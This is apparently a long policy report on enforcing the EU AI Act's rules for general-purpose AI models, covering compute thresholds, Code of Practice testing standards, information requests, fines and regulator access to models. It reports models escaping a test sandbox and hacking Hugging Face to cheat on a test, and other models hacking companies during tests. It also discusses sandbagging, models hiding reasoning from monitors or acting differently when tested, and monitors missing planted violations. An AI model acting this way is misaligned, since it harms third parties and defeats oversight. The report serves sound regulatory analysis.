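The Act gives no figure for the lower boundary, above which a model counts as a GPAI model. The Commission supplied one in July 2025 in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). According to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a model generally counts if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or create images or video from text. BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* (2025), a law firm note, explains that a one-billion-parameter model would need roughly this much compute if its developer trained it on a very large data set. By the formula, that means about 17 trillion tokens.

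The Commission's preliminary threshold was ten times lower. The Future of Life Institute's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, describing the April 2025 version, puts a third of the threshold at about 3 × 10^21, so the full threshold was 10^22. A model with one billion parameters would have crossed it after training on fewer than two trillion tokens. Raising the threshold exempted many small developers from the documentation duties.

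Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the 70-billion-parameter model above, a third is 2.1 × 10^24 operations, the equivalent of training it on another five trillion tokens. A hospital that fine-tuned the model (trained it further for a special purpose) on one billion tokens of medical text would use about 4.2 × 10^20 operations, or one five-thousandth of the threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* accordingly says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

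When a modifier does not know how much compute the original model took, the guidelines use a fixed figure, which Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives as a third of 10^23, or a third of 10^25 for models with systemic risk. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that the final text calls the one-third rule an "indicative criterion", applies it only to downstream companies and limits their duties to the modification. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes a case-by-case assessment of whether the model has changed significantly, with the one-third figure as a presumption. A small amount of training that removes a model's safeguards could therefore still raise the question of whether the change is significant,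 though the modifier would have a good argument that it is exempt because it stayed below the threshold.

### Compute as a stand-in for risk

The law defines systemic risk relative to the most advanced models of the day, so the definition changes as the field advances. Because the threshold is a fixed number of operations, it can cover models that don't pose systemic risk and miss models that do.

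A compute threshold can cover too many models. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter made this criticism in a statement reproduced on Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. They wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it. When the Act passed, a handful of models exceeded the threshold of 10^25 operations, but the experts cited estimates that hundreds would exceed it within a few years. Most of those would no longer be near the frontier.

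The threshold can also miss models that matter. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only the parameters in use add to the operation count. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 40 billion at a time, trained on 15 trillion tokens, needs about 3.6 × 10^24 operations. This puts it below the threshold, but it may well outperform an older model with 400 billion parameters that is far above it. Capability also grows after training, when users give a model software tools or let it work on a problem for longer.

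Defenders of the threshold can reply that the Act uses compute to presume systemic risk, not to measure it. A provider that notifies the Commission can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria that include benchmark results, the kinds of input and output the model handles, and its number of business users. So the threshold mainly decides whether the company has to make the case, as it does for models above the threshold, or the Commission does. Compute is also a practical criterion because a company knows its training budget before the model exists, but learns what the model can do only afterwards, from tests whose quality is open to dispute.

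This is a good argument for having a threshold, but a weaker one for leaving it at 10^25. Companies above the threshold have good reason to contest the presumption, but nobody has a reason to tell the Commission about a dangerous model below it, so the office's specialists have to find such models themselves. They will have less time to look if hundreds of companies contest the presumption for ordinary models. The drafting experts asked the Commission for several remedies, including a higher threshold, a fast way to contest the presumption and criteria that take account of capabilities. Raising the threshold regularly is the best of these, because it would reduce the paperwork without weakening the Commission's power to designate models.

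### Who wrote the Code of Practice

The threshold determines which providers must evaluate their models for systemic risk. The Code's Safety and Security chapter covers how well they must do it. Three chairs and six vice-chairs drafted the chapter between autumn 2024 and July 2025. The AI Office appointed them and the experts for the other chapters, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). The selection criteria included expertise and independence, and the chairs could have no financial interest in the outcome.

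Several of them had worked on model testing. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker mentions Matthias Samwald's research on evaluations and notes that Nitarshan Rajkumar co-founded the UK's AI Security Institute, where Alexander Zacherl was an early member of staff. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI scientist, chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk.

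About 1,000 people attended the meeting that opened the drafting on 30 September 2024. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* reports that more than two-thirds of them were independent experts and academics, 4% were from model providers and 21% were from other parts of industry. The providers had more influence than their share suggests, because the chairs also held workshops for them.

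*Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the chairs Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2024), describes the AI Office's part as "organisational support and legal advice". The consultancy Technopolis Group also helped the office with the preparation. Legal advice can shape a text considerably because it limits what the drafters may ask of companies, and the chairs later wrote of "challenging legal constraints". But the chairs were independent enough to publish a list of demands to the Commission on the day the Code came out. The office's technical staff now have to interpret wording that outsiders chose.

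### How rigorously a provider must test

The first draft (14 November 2024) set a high standard in general terms. It asked for "best-in-class" evaluation practices, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published first draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. *EU's draft AI code*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, also quotes the phrase "high scientific rigour". The chairs received 354 responses to a survey on this draft, and many people wanted to know what such phrases meant.

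The second draft, published five weeks later, answered them at length. It defined a state-of-the-art evaluation as one that most AI safety researchers would accept as among the best indicators of what a model can do or tends to do. The definition excluded saturated benchmarks, which the leading models have nearly solved, and any method that the AI Office listed as insufficiently rigorous.

The draft then divided rigour into four parts. Internal validity means that the result is true of the test itself and is not caused by a flaw in the method. External validity means that the result is a good guide to what the model will do elsewhere. A reproducible evaluation gives other researchers the same result when they repeat it, and a portable one is easy for them to run on other models. These terms come from experimental science and machine-learning research, although the measures cite no papers.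 Providers were to check, for instance, that the test questions had not leaked into the training data, and to respect "canary strings", unique markers that researchers put in test files so that developers can find those files and exclude them from training.

A requirement for "large enough sample sizes" can change the conclusion of a test. Suppose a model fails a hacking task in all ten attempts. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time would still do this in about one in 18 such tests, and an attacker who could try five times with that model would have a 76% chance of at least one success. With 100 straight failures instead of ten, a specialist could rule out success rates above 3%, rather than 25%, with about the same confidence.

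The second draft also covered elicitation, the work of drawing out everything a model can do. It aimed to prevent providers from reporting low scores because testers had used poor instructions, withheld useful tools, or failed to notice that the model was deliberately underperforming. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* warns that techniques ranging from careful prompts to outside tools can raise a model's performance after training, so a careless test will underestimate it.

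To make all this measurable, the chairs proposed numerical targets:

- Of the evaluations a provider used for its highest risk level, 80% should be state of the art, and other people should have reproduced 50%.
- Of all the evaluations it used as evidence, 75% should have high internal and external validity, and 100% should state their uncertainty.
- For the most serious risks, engineers should spend 75% as many hours on elicitation as on the company's largest project outside safety.

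For those risks, the key results should also receive as thorough a review as a paper submitted to a major machine-learning conference.

*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an industry position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, opposed the targets. It argued that a quota of engineering hours would lock in current methods and discourage companies from automating work such as red-teaming. This objection is strong, because a company that built a tool to do a month of elicitation in a day would have scored worse for it. The paper also opposed giving outside evaluators unrestricted access to models, testing models as part of finished systems, and reviewing adherence every six months.

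*Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) contained no numerical targets and said not to expect any in the final version. It said the chairs had made the reporting duties more precise instead. Industry had asked for this change, though the chairs had themselves called the targets preliminary.

Other readers thought the text was becoming too weak. Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to “mitigate the risks”* counted 107 uses of "appropriate" in the safety and security part and asked who would decide what the word meant. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* comments, from a company that hosts openly available models, objected that the draft discouraged providers from sharing evaluations, which the previous draft had encouraged. Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, compared GPAI models to car engines, for which regulators set safety standards because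 so many vehicles depend on them. The comparison supports testing a model thoroughly even when nobody yet knows all its uses.

The final text, published on 10 July 2025, contained 10 commitments for models with systemic risk, down from 19 in the second draft and 16 in the third. It kept the duty to test rigorously, but in a different form.

| | Second draft, December 2024 | Final text, July 2025 |
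|---|---|---|
| State of the art | What most AI safety researchers would accept as among the best | The forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice |
| Parts of rigour | Internal validity, external validity, reproducibility, portability | The same without portability |
| Elicitation | Best-known combination of techniques; hours target | At least state of the art; must match likely misusers and expected use |
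| Numerical targets | Yes | None |
| Time for testers | "Enough" | Enough to work competently; at least 20 business days suits most cases |
| Sharing of methods | Commitment to make tools and best practice available | A recital that recognises the advantages |

Industry did not get everything it wanted. The final chapter requires a review of the provider's safety framework every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason to doubt the framework, but it still requires independent outside evaluators. A provider can do without them only if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it has searched properly and found nobody qualified. The provider must also test the model with the kinds of tools people will probably connect to it.

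The AI Office gained most from the reporting duties. A provider's report must describe how it ran and scored each relevant evaluation and how it elicited the model's capabilities, and must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. The office can ask for more. Raw samples let a specialist see, for example, that a model stopped early because of a software bug. A target for the percentage of "valid" evaluations would have relied on the company's own judgment of its work, so replacing targets with evidence was a good change for a regulator with the staff to read it.

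### Does "state of the art" keep the rule current?

The chairs could not easily have dropped the phrase "state of the art", because the Act uses it. Laws are written this way because test methods become outdated quickly. A provider that keeps running the benchmark it used in July 2025 after every leading model can solve it falls below the standard, without anyone having to amend the Code. A list of approved tests would have let that provider keep using the benchmark until the next revision.

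It is hard to say what the standard requires at any given time. The final glossary defines best practice as what providers of GPAI models with systemic risk accept among themselves, and the state of the art as something beyond that. The supervised companies therefore set the regulator's baseline. The second draft used a more independent test, the opinion of most AI safety researchers, but nobody keeps a register of those researchers or polls them. The word "appropriate" doesn't make the standard clearer, because the glossary defines it partly by reference to best practice and the state of the art.

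The Commission would find some accusations of poor testing easier to prove than others. One provider might run its hacking evaluation once, without tools, on questions that had leaked into the training data. No serious researcher would defend this, and the Commission could draw most of its argument from the Code's list of ways to show validity. Another provider might test carefully, with good tools and many attempts, but not fine-tune the model for the task, while a competitor that fine-tuned a similar model found much greater hacking skill. To establish an infringement in the second case, the Commission would have to show that fine-tuning was already part of the state of the art and that the provider should have known it. If the office learned of the competitor's technique from a confidential report, it would struggle even to make the accusation without revealing a trade secret.

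Published comparisons can help with the second case. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the practices of eight AI companies, including OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek, with the Code's elicitation rule. It records, for example, whether they varied the amount of computing a model could use during a test. If most leading companies publicly report a practice, another provider can hardly claim that it was unknown. But such a comparison covers only what companies choose to publish, and it shows common practice more reliably than best practice.

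The Code also requires signatories to record why they chose the methods they rely on, and to give the AI Office that record on request. The office can then examine a company's reasons before it has to prove that another method was better. In disputed cases, it can also run its own tests.

The phrase therefore works as a minimum standard that rises over time, and the Commission can enforce it against bad testing. It is too vague to justify penalising a provider whose testing is good but not the best, at least until the office says more about what it expects. The official list of inadequate methods proposed in the second draft would have helped, because a company could not claim it didn't know a method was inadequate after the office had publicly rejected it. The office could still publish such a list as guidance without a new law. The chairs wanted it to issue such guidance continually, alongside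 a review of the chapter about every two years.

### The template for fundamental rights impact assessments

On 16 November 2026 the Commission published a draft questionnaire for deployers, the organisations that use high-risk AI systems. Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers to assess a system's likely effects on people's fundamental rights before using it. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. The article exempts systems for critical infrastructure.

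A city that wants to use software to help decide who receives housing benefit would have to describe how and how often it will use the software, which groups it will affect and how it could harm them. It would also have to say which staff will oversee the software and what they will do if something goes wrong. Some of this is ordinary administration, but the city cannot judge the risk to, say, applicants with foreign names unless it knows how often the software makes mistakes about them, and that information usually has to come from the company that built it. A draft explanatory notice, published with the template, covers how the duty of the deployer (here, the city) relates to that of the provider (the company).

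The AI Office wrote the template with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The template follows the order of the article and breaks each requirement into questions. Once it is final, deployers must use it and send the results to their national market surveillance authority, the body that checks AI systems on the market. The Commission plans an online version to make the form easier to fill in.

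Many of the people who will complete the template need help. *Assessing high-risk AI* (2025), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), found that many developers and users of AI in high-risk areas do not know how to assess risks to fundamental rights systematically, and that few are aware of the range of rights at stake. In a 2025 statement, the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI) had asked for meaningful public consultation on the template and guidance on how to carry out the assessments.

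Besides inviting comments, the AI Office has asked deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems. This can expose faults that readers tend to miss, such as a question that nobody in the organisation can answer, or one that two departments answer differently. Deployers had until 4 December 2026 to volunteer. If too many did, the office will choose a group balanced by size, type of organisation, use of AI and member state. Volunteers are probably better prepared than most organisations, and the office cannot correct for that, so the trial may make the form look easier than a small town will find it. The public can comment until 15 January 2027, which leaves the office about ten months to finish the template before the duty applies on 2 December 2027.

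## Requesting and reading companies' evidence

Much of what the AI Office knows about a model comes from the company that built it. Until August 2026, the office relied on what providers reported under the Act and the Code or chose to explain in meetings. It can now demand documents and answers, and the Commission can fine a company that withholds them or provides incorrect ones. By early December, the office had sent information requests to more than 30 companies, but the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic, the two under the closest scrutiny.

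### The information request

Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission ask a GPAI provider for the documentation the Act obliges it to keep, and for any other information necessary to assess its compliance. A request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline (European Commission, *Article 91*). The stated purpose limits what the Commission can ask for. An official checking how a provider assessed the risk of hacking can ask for test logs, but would struggle to justify asking for the company's price list.

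The office called its first requests "simple" requests. The term comes from competition law, where, as Orrick (2024) points out, the Commission gained its experience of such investigations. In a competition case, a company may decline to answer a simple request and risks a fine only if its answer is incorrect or misleading. If the Commission instead demands the information by a binding decision, the company must answer, can also be fined for not answering, and can challenge the decision in court.

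The AI Act doesn't make this distinction. Article 91 mentions only requests, and Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with one or for giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request is "finable on its own". Ignoring a simple request is therefore riskier under the AI Act than in a competition case. A company that ignored one might argue that the title had misled it, especially because Article 91 requires the request to warn only about fines for faulty answers. The Commission could remove the doubt by repeating the request and mentioning the fine for not answering.

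Article 101 caps the fine for every offence it lists at 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1% or 7.5 million euros, for companies that fail to answer a request or refuse access to a model. Those figures appear to come from Article 99, which sets them for misleading national authorities. For a company with a turnover of 10 billion euros, the maximum is 300 million euros, not 100 million. The Commission has to show intent or negligence and keep the fine proportionate, so a small error in a long reply is unlikely to bring a fine near the maximum.

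### From a request to a fine

The office still prefers to use technical compliance dialogues, which are informal exchanges with a company about how it assesses and reduces risks. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the office will if anything intensify these exchanges. The office can also invite a provider to a structured dialogue, which is more formal, before it requests information, asks for access to a model or orders the company to change something.

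During a structured dialogue about such an order, the provider can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can make them legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this with competition law, where companies can resolve an investigation by promising to change their behaviour, without a formal finding that they broke the rules. Lawyers can draft the commitment, but a specialist has to judge whether anyone could check it. "We will improve our monitoring" is too vague to enforce, but the Commission could enforce a promise that the monitor will catch at least 95% of planted violations in a quarterly test, with the results going to the AI Office.

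If the company offers nothing acceptable, the Commission can order it to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 93 allows an order to reduce a risk only if a formal evaluation of the model has raised a serious and substantiated concern, so documents alone are not enough.

Fines follow a separate procedure, set out in the implementing regulation that the European Commission adopted on 20 July 2026 and that entered into force on 10 August. The Commission opens proceedings, though it may use its investigative powers first. If it concludes that the provider broke the rules, it sends the provider preliminary findings. The provider can see the Commission's file only after that. Its written response can be up to 50 pages long, excluding annexes that contain only evidence.

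The Commission then either imposes a fine or closes the proceedings. It can reopen them if it relied on incorrect or incomplete information, if the company breaks a binding commitment, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It can do this if there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health, and the evidence at first sight shows an infringement. The case team would have to use the evidence it already had to argue that both conditions were met.

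The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the infringement or, if the infringement continues, from the day it stops. Any information request, even a routine one, restarts this period, as does an invitation to a structured dialogue. The total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court.

Christoph's best guide to the likely pace is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Its duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. The AI Office is moving at a similar speed. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).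 A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

### A case team at work

The following case is invented because neither the Commission's job notices nor its procedural rules describe a case team's ordinary week. Most public statements about the requests come from Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, and its spokespeople, who have no reason to explain how a specialist reads a test log. The case uses the tasks listed in the notices and the formalities set out in the rules.

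When a provider sends the office its report on a new model, a paralegal logs it, checks that the attachments open and records the deadline for any missing parts. In an evaluation or a fining case, a document counts as received only when the Commission acknowledges it. It doesn't count if the file is unusable, contains malware or has an electronic signature that the Commission cannot verify. A team that may later rely on a report has good reason to apply the same standard from the start.

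A specialist then compares the report with the test data. The company reports that the model succeeded in 12 of 400 attempts at a set of hacking tasks, or 3%. The company's safety framework requires stronger safeguards at 5%. But the log contains 460 attempts, 60 of which the company left out of its report as "tool errors". If all 60 were genuine failures, the success rate falls to 2.6%. If 20 of them would have succeeded had the tool worked, the rate rises to 7%, and the company should have strengthened its safeguards.

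The Code requires five random samples of inputs and outputs, which are too few to detect rare behaviour reliably. If a model cheats in 5% of its attempts, five random samples will contain no cheating 77% of the time. The specialist would need 59 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Asking for a numbered list of all attempts and choosing the samples itself would also be safer for the office.

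By the end of the week, the specialist has a list of doubts and a draft question for each.

| Claim in the report | What the specialist noticed | Draft question |
|---|---|---|
| The model succeeded in 12 of 400 attempts | The log has 460 | Please send the 60 excluded logs, the rule for excluding them and the date you adopted it |
| The company tested the model it sells | The tests ended three weeks before training did | Which versions came after the tested one, and what changed? |
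| Monitoring found no misuse in a month | The report gives no figure for misuse that the monitor misses | Have you tested the monitor with planted misuse? Please send the results |
| Outside experts reviewed the tests | The experts' letter mentions only a summary | What exactly did the experts receive, and what did they write back? |

The specialist originally wrote the first question as "Why did you hide 60 attempts?" The lawyer on the team changed it, partly because it assumes what the office still has to prove. A company would probably also invoke the protection recognised in *Orkem*, a 1989 competition judgment in which the Court of Justice held that the Commission may demand facts and documents but may not force a company to admit an infringement. The new version asks for the logs and the exclusion rule, which will reveal any bad reason for excluding the attempts.

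The specialist also corrects the lawyer's requests. Lawyers like to ask for "all data relating to the evaluation" to avoid missing anything. For a large model, this could mean millions of pages of transcripts, and the company could comply in full while hiding the important ones among the rest. A specialist who knows how companies store test results can ask for the right folder.

Some files start with a report from outside the office. In summer 2026, the European Commission opened three channels for these reports, described in its announcement of the start of enforcement. Anyone can complain about the AI systems that the office supervises. People who work with providers can report violations through a whistleblower tool. Through the third channel, downstream providers, the companies that build products on someone else's model, can complain that the model's provider has broken any of its duties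 under Articles 53 to 55, according to the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Two of the three channels require the complainant's name, PPC Land reports, and the office keeps case files for ten years after closing them.

Downstream complaints are often easier to check than others. If a start-up complains that a model's documentation omits a limitation that makes the start-up's product fail, a specialist can read the documentation and try to reproduce the failure. If the complaint leads to proceedings, the Commission must hear the start-up before closing them.

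A tip from an employee needs more care. Suppose an engineer reports that colleagues deleted the worst results of a biological-risk test. If the office asks the company about deleted biology results, the company will know that someone talked, and perhaps who. The office would do better to ask for a complete list of attempts in all the company's tests of dangerous capabilities, with their storage records. This request covers the deleted results without singling them out, and the evidence comes from the company itself. The source matters because the procedural rules treat people who volunteer documents as having agreed that the accused company may get access to them, subject to protection for confidential information.

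### The requests of August 2026

The requests of 24 August went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Virkkunen told Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but in October Virkkunen told the German news agency dpa that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms (Inside IT, *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken*, 2026).

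Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers in the EU, says the office's approach was very cooperative until August. The requests, according to Mätzler, showed that the office now expected every provider to have checked whether its model counts as a GPAI model and whether it poses systemic risk, written the documentation, appointed a representative in the EU, and either signed the Code or complied with its three chapters in another way. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55, such as testing and incident reporting.

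Virkkunen gave more detail in a speech to the Scientific Panel on 9 October, which Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The requests to providers of the most advanced models covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. In Dublin five days later, Virkkunen also mentioned outside evaluation and monitoring how people use the models.

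In May, before the powers applied, Christoph said the office could begin by sending requests to all the Code's signatories as a routine check, or wait for a particular failure. The office chose something close to the first option. This was sensible, because a specialist with 30 answers to the same question can see which company has no plan for an escaped model when most of the others do. The comparison also gives the office some idea of what "state of the art" means in practice, although 30 sets of answers take a long time to read.

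Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Missing documentation for one of these models is therefore not yet an infringement.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Two incidents that summer made the companies' answers more urgent. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, including its flagship, Sol, had broken out of a secure test environment. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked into Hugging Face's production systems to cheat on the test. Tech Policy Press reports that OpenAI called it an unprecedented security incident. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity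 tests.

Both providers told the Commission before they told the public, officials said in a news report carried by Euronext. They also voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as relayed by Constantin. It is unclear whether the requests were part of the August round or came later. Stanciuc dates them to October.

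The Commission has publicly expressed confidence that it has the powers it needs. On 11 September, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that it could restrict or even recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had never before mentioned a recall in connection with actual incidents. The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reports that Virkkunen called the existing rules adequate for rogue agents.

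Lawyers quoted by Euronews doubt it. Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before the company places it on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines that as a planned trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and nobody planned for these models to attack anyone. An escaped model is not on the market either, because the company has not supplied it to anybody. The exemption does end when a developer releases something, and *Beware!*, a 2025 paper on the Act and AI research, warns that even academics may become liable when they publish their work on platforms such as GitHub.

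The Commission has three replies, some stronger than others. The first depends on whether Sol was already on sale in the EU when the test took place, which OpenAI could easily clarify. If it was, this was not pre-release testing, at least for that model. Article 55 requires providers to keep evaluating models with systemic risk, and an evaluation required by the Act can hardly fall outside its scope.

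The second reply is that some duties begin during development. A provider must notify the Commission once it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models, and Article 55 requires the provider to assess risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission treats everything after the start of the main training run as part of one model's life, both before and after release. People familiar with the Commission's preparations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This reading is reasonable, but a court might apply the general exemption for testing as written.

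The third reply applies whether or not the test is exempt. Either way, OpenAI learned from the test that its models could find an unknown flaw, leave a closed environment and break into another company. If OpenAI sells those models, or others built in much the same way, their risk assessments should account for this. A provider that left the assessments unchanged would be breaching a duty that covers products on the market.

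This is the Commission's strongest argument, partly because of the dates. The break-in happened before the power to fine began to apply on 2 August 2026, so OpenAI would object to a fine for conduct in July. It could not make that objection about a risk assessment that was still out of date in September.

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident by results such as death, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure and serious harm to property. Whether a break-in at Hugging Face qualifies depends on what the models damaged or took. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the hack under the Act, so it seems to have preferred reporting to arguing about the definition. Reporting the hack doesn't commit OpenAI to the Commission's view of the other duties.

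Specialists and lawyers can therefore begin with a few factual questions. Which model versions were involved, and which were on sale in the EU on that day? Had anyone at the company listed escape as a risk of the test, and what did they expect to stop it? When did the first alert go out, and when did a person read it? What did the company change afterwards in the models it sells?

The office would also like to compare OpenAI's account with Hugging Face's logs. But Article 91 covers only the provider of the model concerned, so Hugging Face would have to hand the logs over voluntarily. It has an obvious reason to help because it was the victim.

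The additional questions the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn fit the third reply well. According to a Rapporteur report that Uuk summarised in November, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. The last question does not depend on whether the Act covered the tests.

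### What documents can establish

In the same round of questions, the Commission asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Companies monitor a model partly by having another AI system read its reasoning and actions and flag anything suspicious. This works less well if the model does more of its reasoning in a form the monitor cannot read, or behaves differently when it detects a test.

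The office can't tell from the number of alerts alone whether a company's monitor is missing more violations by newer models. Suppose a company plants 100 violations by each of two models in a test, and its monitor catches 90 by the old model but only 70 by the new one. If the monitor then raises nine correct alerts a month for each model, the old one has probably misbehaved about 10 times a month and the new one about 13, even though the alert counts are the same. The office therefore needs the results of planted tests for several generations of models, which a company that has never run such tests cannot supply.

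Evidence that a company leaves out can also change how a specialist reads the rest. Suppose a provider's risk report concludes that its newest model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, because the model isn't capable enough and the company's monitoring would catch it if it tried. A specialist who has only the report might accept both reasons. The office then obtains 20 examples the company had left out, in which the monitor missed obvious violations.

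The specialist may still agree that the risk is low, since the model is no more capable than before. But its limited capability is now the only reason left to think so. This matters to a regulator because the next model may be capable enough to be unsafe, whereas working monitoring might make that model safe too.

The AI Office can demand examples that a company would prefer to withhold, but a company asked for "examples of monitoring failures" can choose which ones to send. The office can avoid giving it that choice by asking for every failure recorded between two dates. The Commission could then fine the company for an incomplete answer if it left any out. The office would still need a way to discover the omission, such as a whistleblower or an inconsistency between two documents or replies.

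Documents are good evidence of what a company knew and when. They can show that an engineer warned of a weak test environment in May, that a manager read the warning and that the test went ahead in July. That may be all the Commission needs to find negligence. Documents are much weaker evidence that a model cannot do something. If nobody at the company gave the model the right tools and enough time to try, the company will have no result to hand over when the Commission requests information.

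## Testing models for the regulator

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself rather than rely on the company's test results, but by early December 2026 the Commission had not announced any such evaluation. In September, an EU agency started testing Anthropic's Mythos 5, a model with unusual hacking skill, but it did so under a voluntary agreement that took months to negotiate.

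### What Article 92 allows

Under the European Commission's current text of the article, the office must request information before it tests a model for compliance, but not before it tests one to investigate systemic risk. A warning from the Scientific Panel could therefore lead directly to a test. The AI Board gives its view before the test but cannot veto it.

The Act mentions access to source code and access through an API, the connection that customers' software uses to send prompts to a model and receive answers. Under the European Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026, the Commission can demand as much access as the provider's own employees have, if the purpose of the evaluation justifies it.

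| Access | What testers can do with it |
|---|---|
| API | Measure how the model on sale responds, including what it refuses |
| Internal access | Try versions the company doesn't sell, such as one without the training to refuse |
| Model weights | Fine-tune the model, study its inner workings, run it on other computers |
| System state | Pause an agent in the middle of a task, change what it sees and let it continue |
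| Hosting infrastructure | Check that filters and monitors work as the company describes |

The Commission can also set a minimum speed, since 10,000 five-minute attempts at a task would take 35 days if the provider allowed only one at a time. It can also make the provider switch off logs that record the testers' activity. Otherwise the provider could read the questions and prepare its next model for them.

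The office may still be waiting for complete answers to its information requests. If it requested access to a model that is not yet on the market, it would also face a dispute over whether the Act covers testing before release. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, says there is no clear consensus on how the office's powers apply to such models (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). A provider could therefore challenge the access decision in court.

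### The negotiations over Mythos

Anthropic first demonstrated Mythos in April 2026. The model was so good at finding security flaws that the company gave it only to vetted organisations, through Project Glasswing. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, which has no power to compel anyone, was able to test it. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that in May, 30 members of the European Parliament called for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to get access too. Anthropic declined an invitation to meet members of Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because it came at short notice. IAPP quotes a Commission spokesperson promising that the Commission would get access, "if needed", once its powers began in August.

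At the end of May, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Agreeing on terms took three more months. Pisonero Hernández reported in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* that European officials still had to set up a framework for using the model securely. The parties also had to settle how much Anthropic could see of EU systems while European bodies used the model.

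Then the US government issued a directive barring foreign nationals from using Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to switch the model off worldwide, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. The government lifted the restriction on 30 June, but Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing the model.

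OpenAI gave ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra much more quickly, within about a week of the model's release on 3 September. ENISA already had access to an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Cyber (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*), and that earlier arrangement may have helped.

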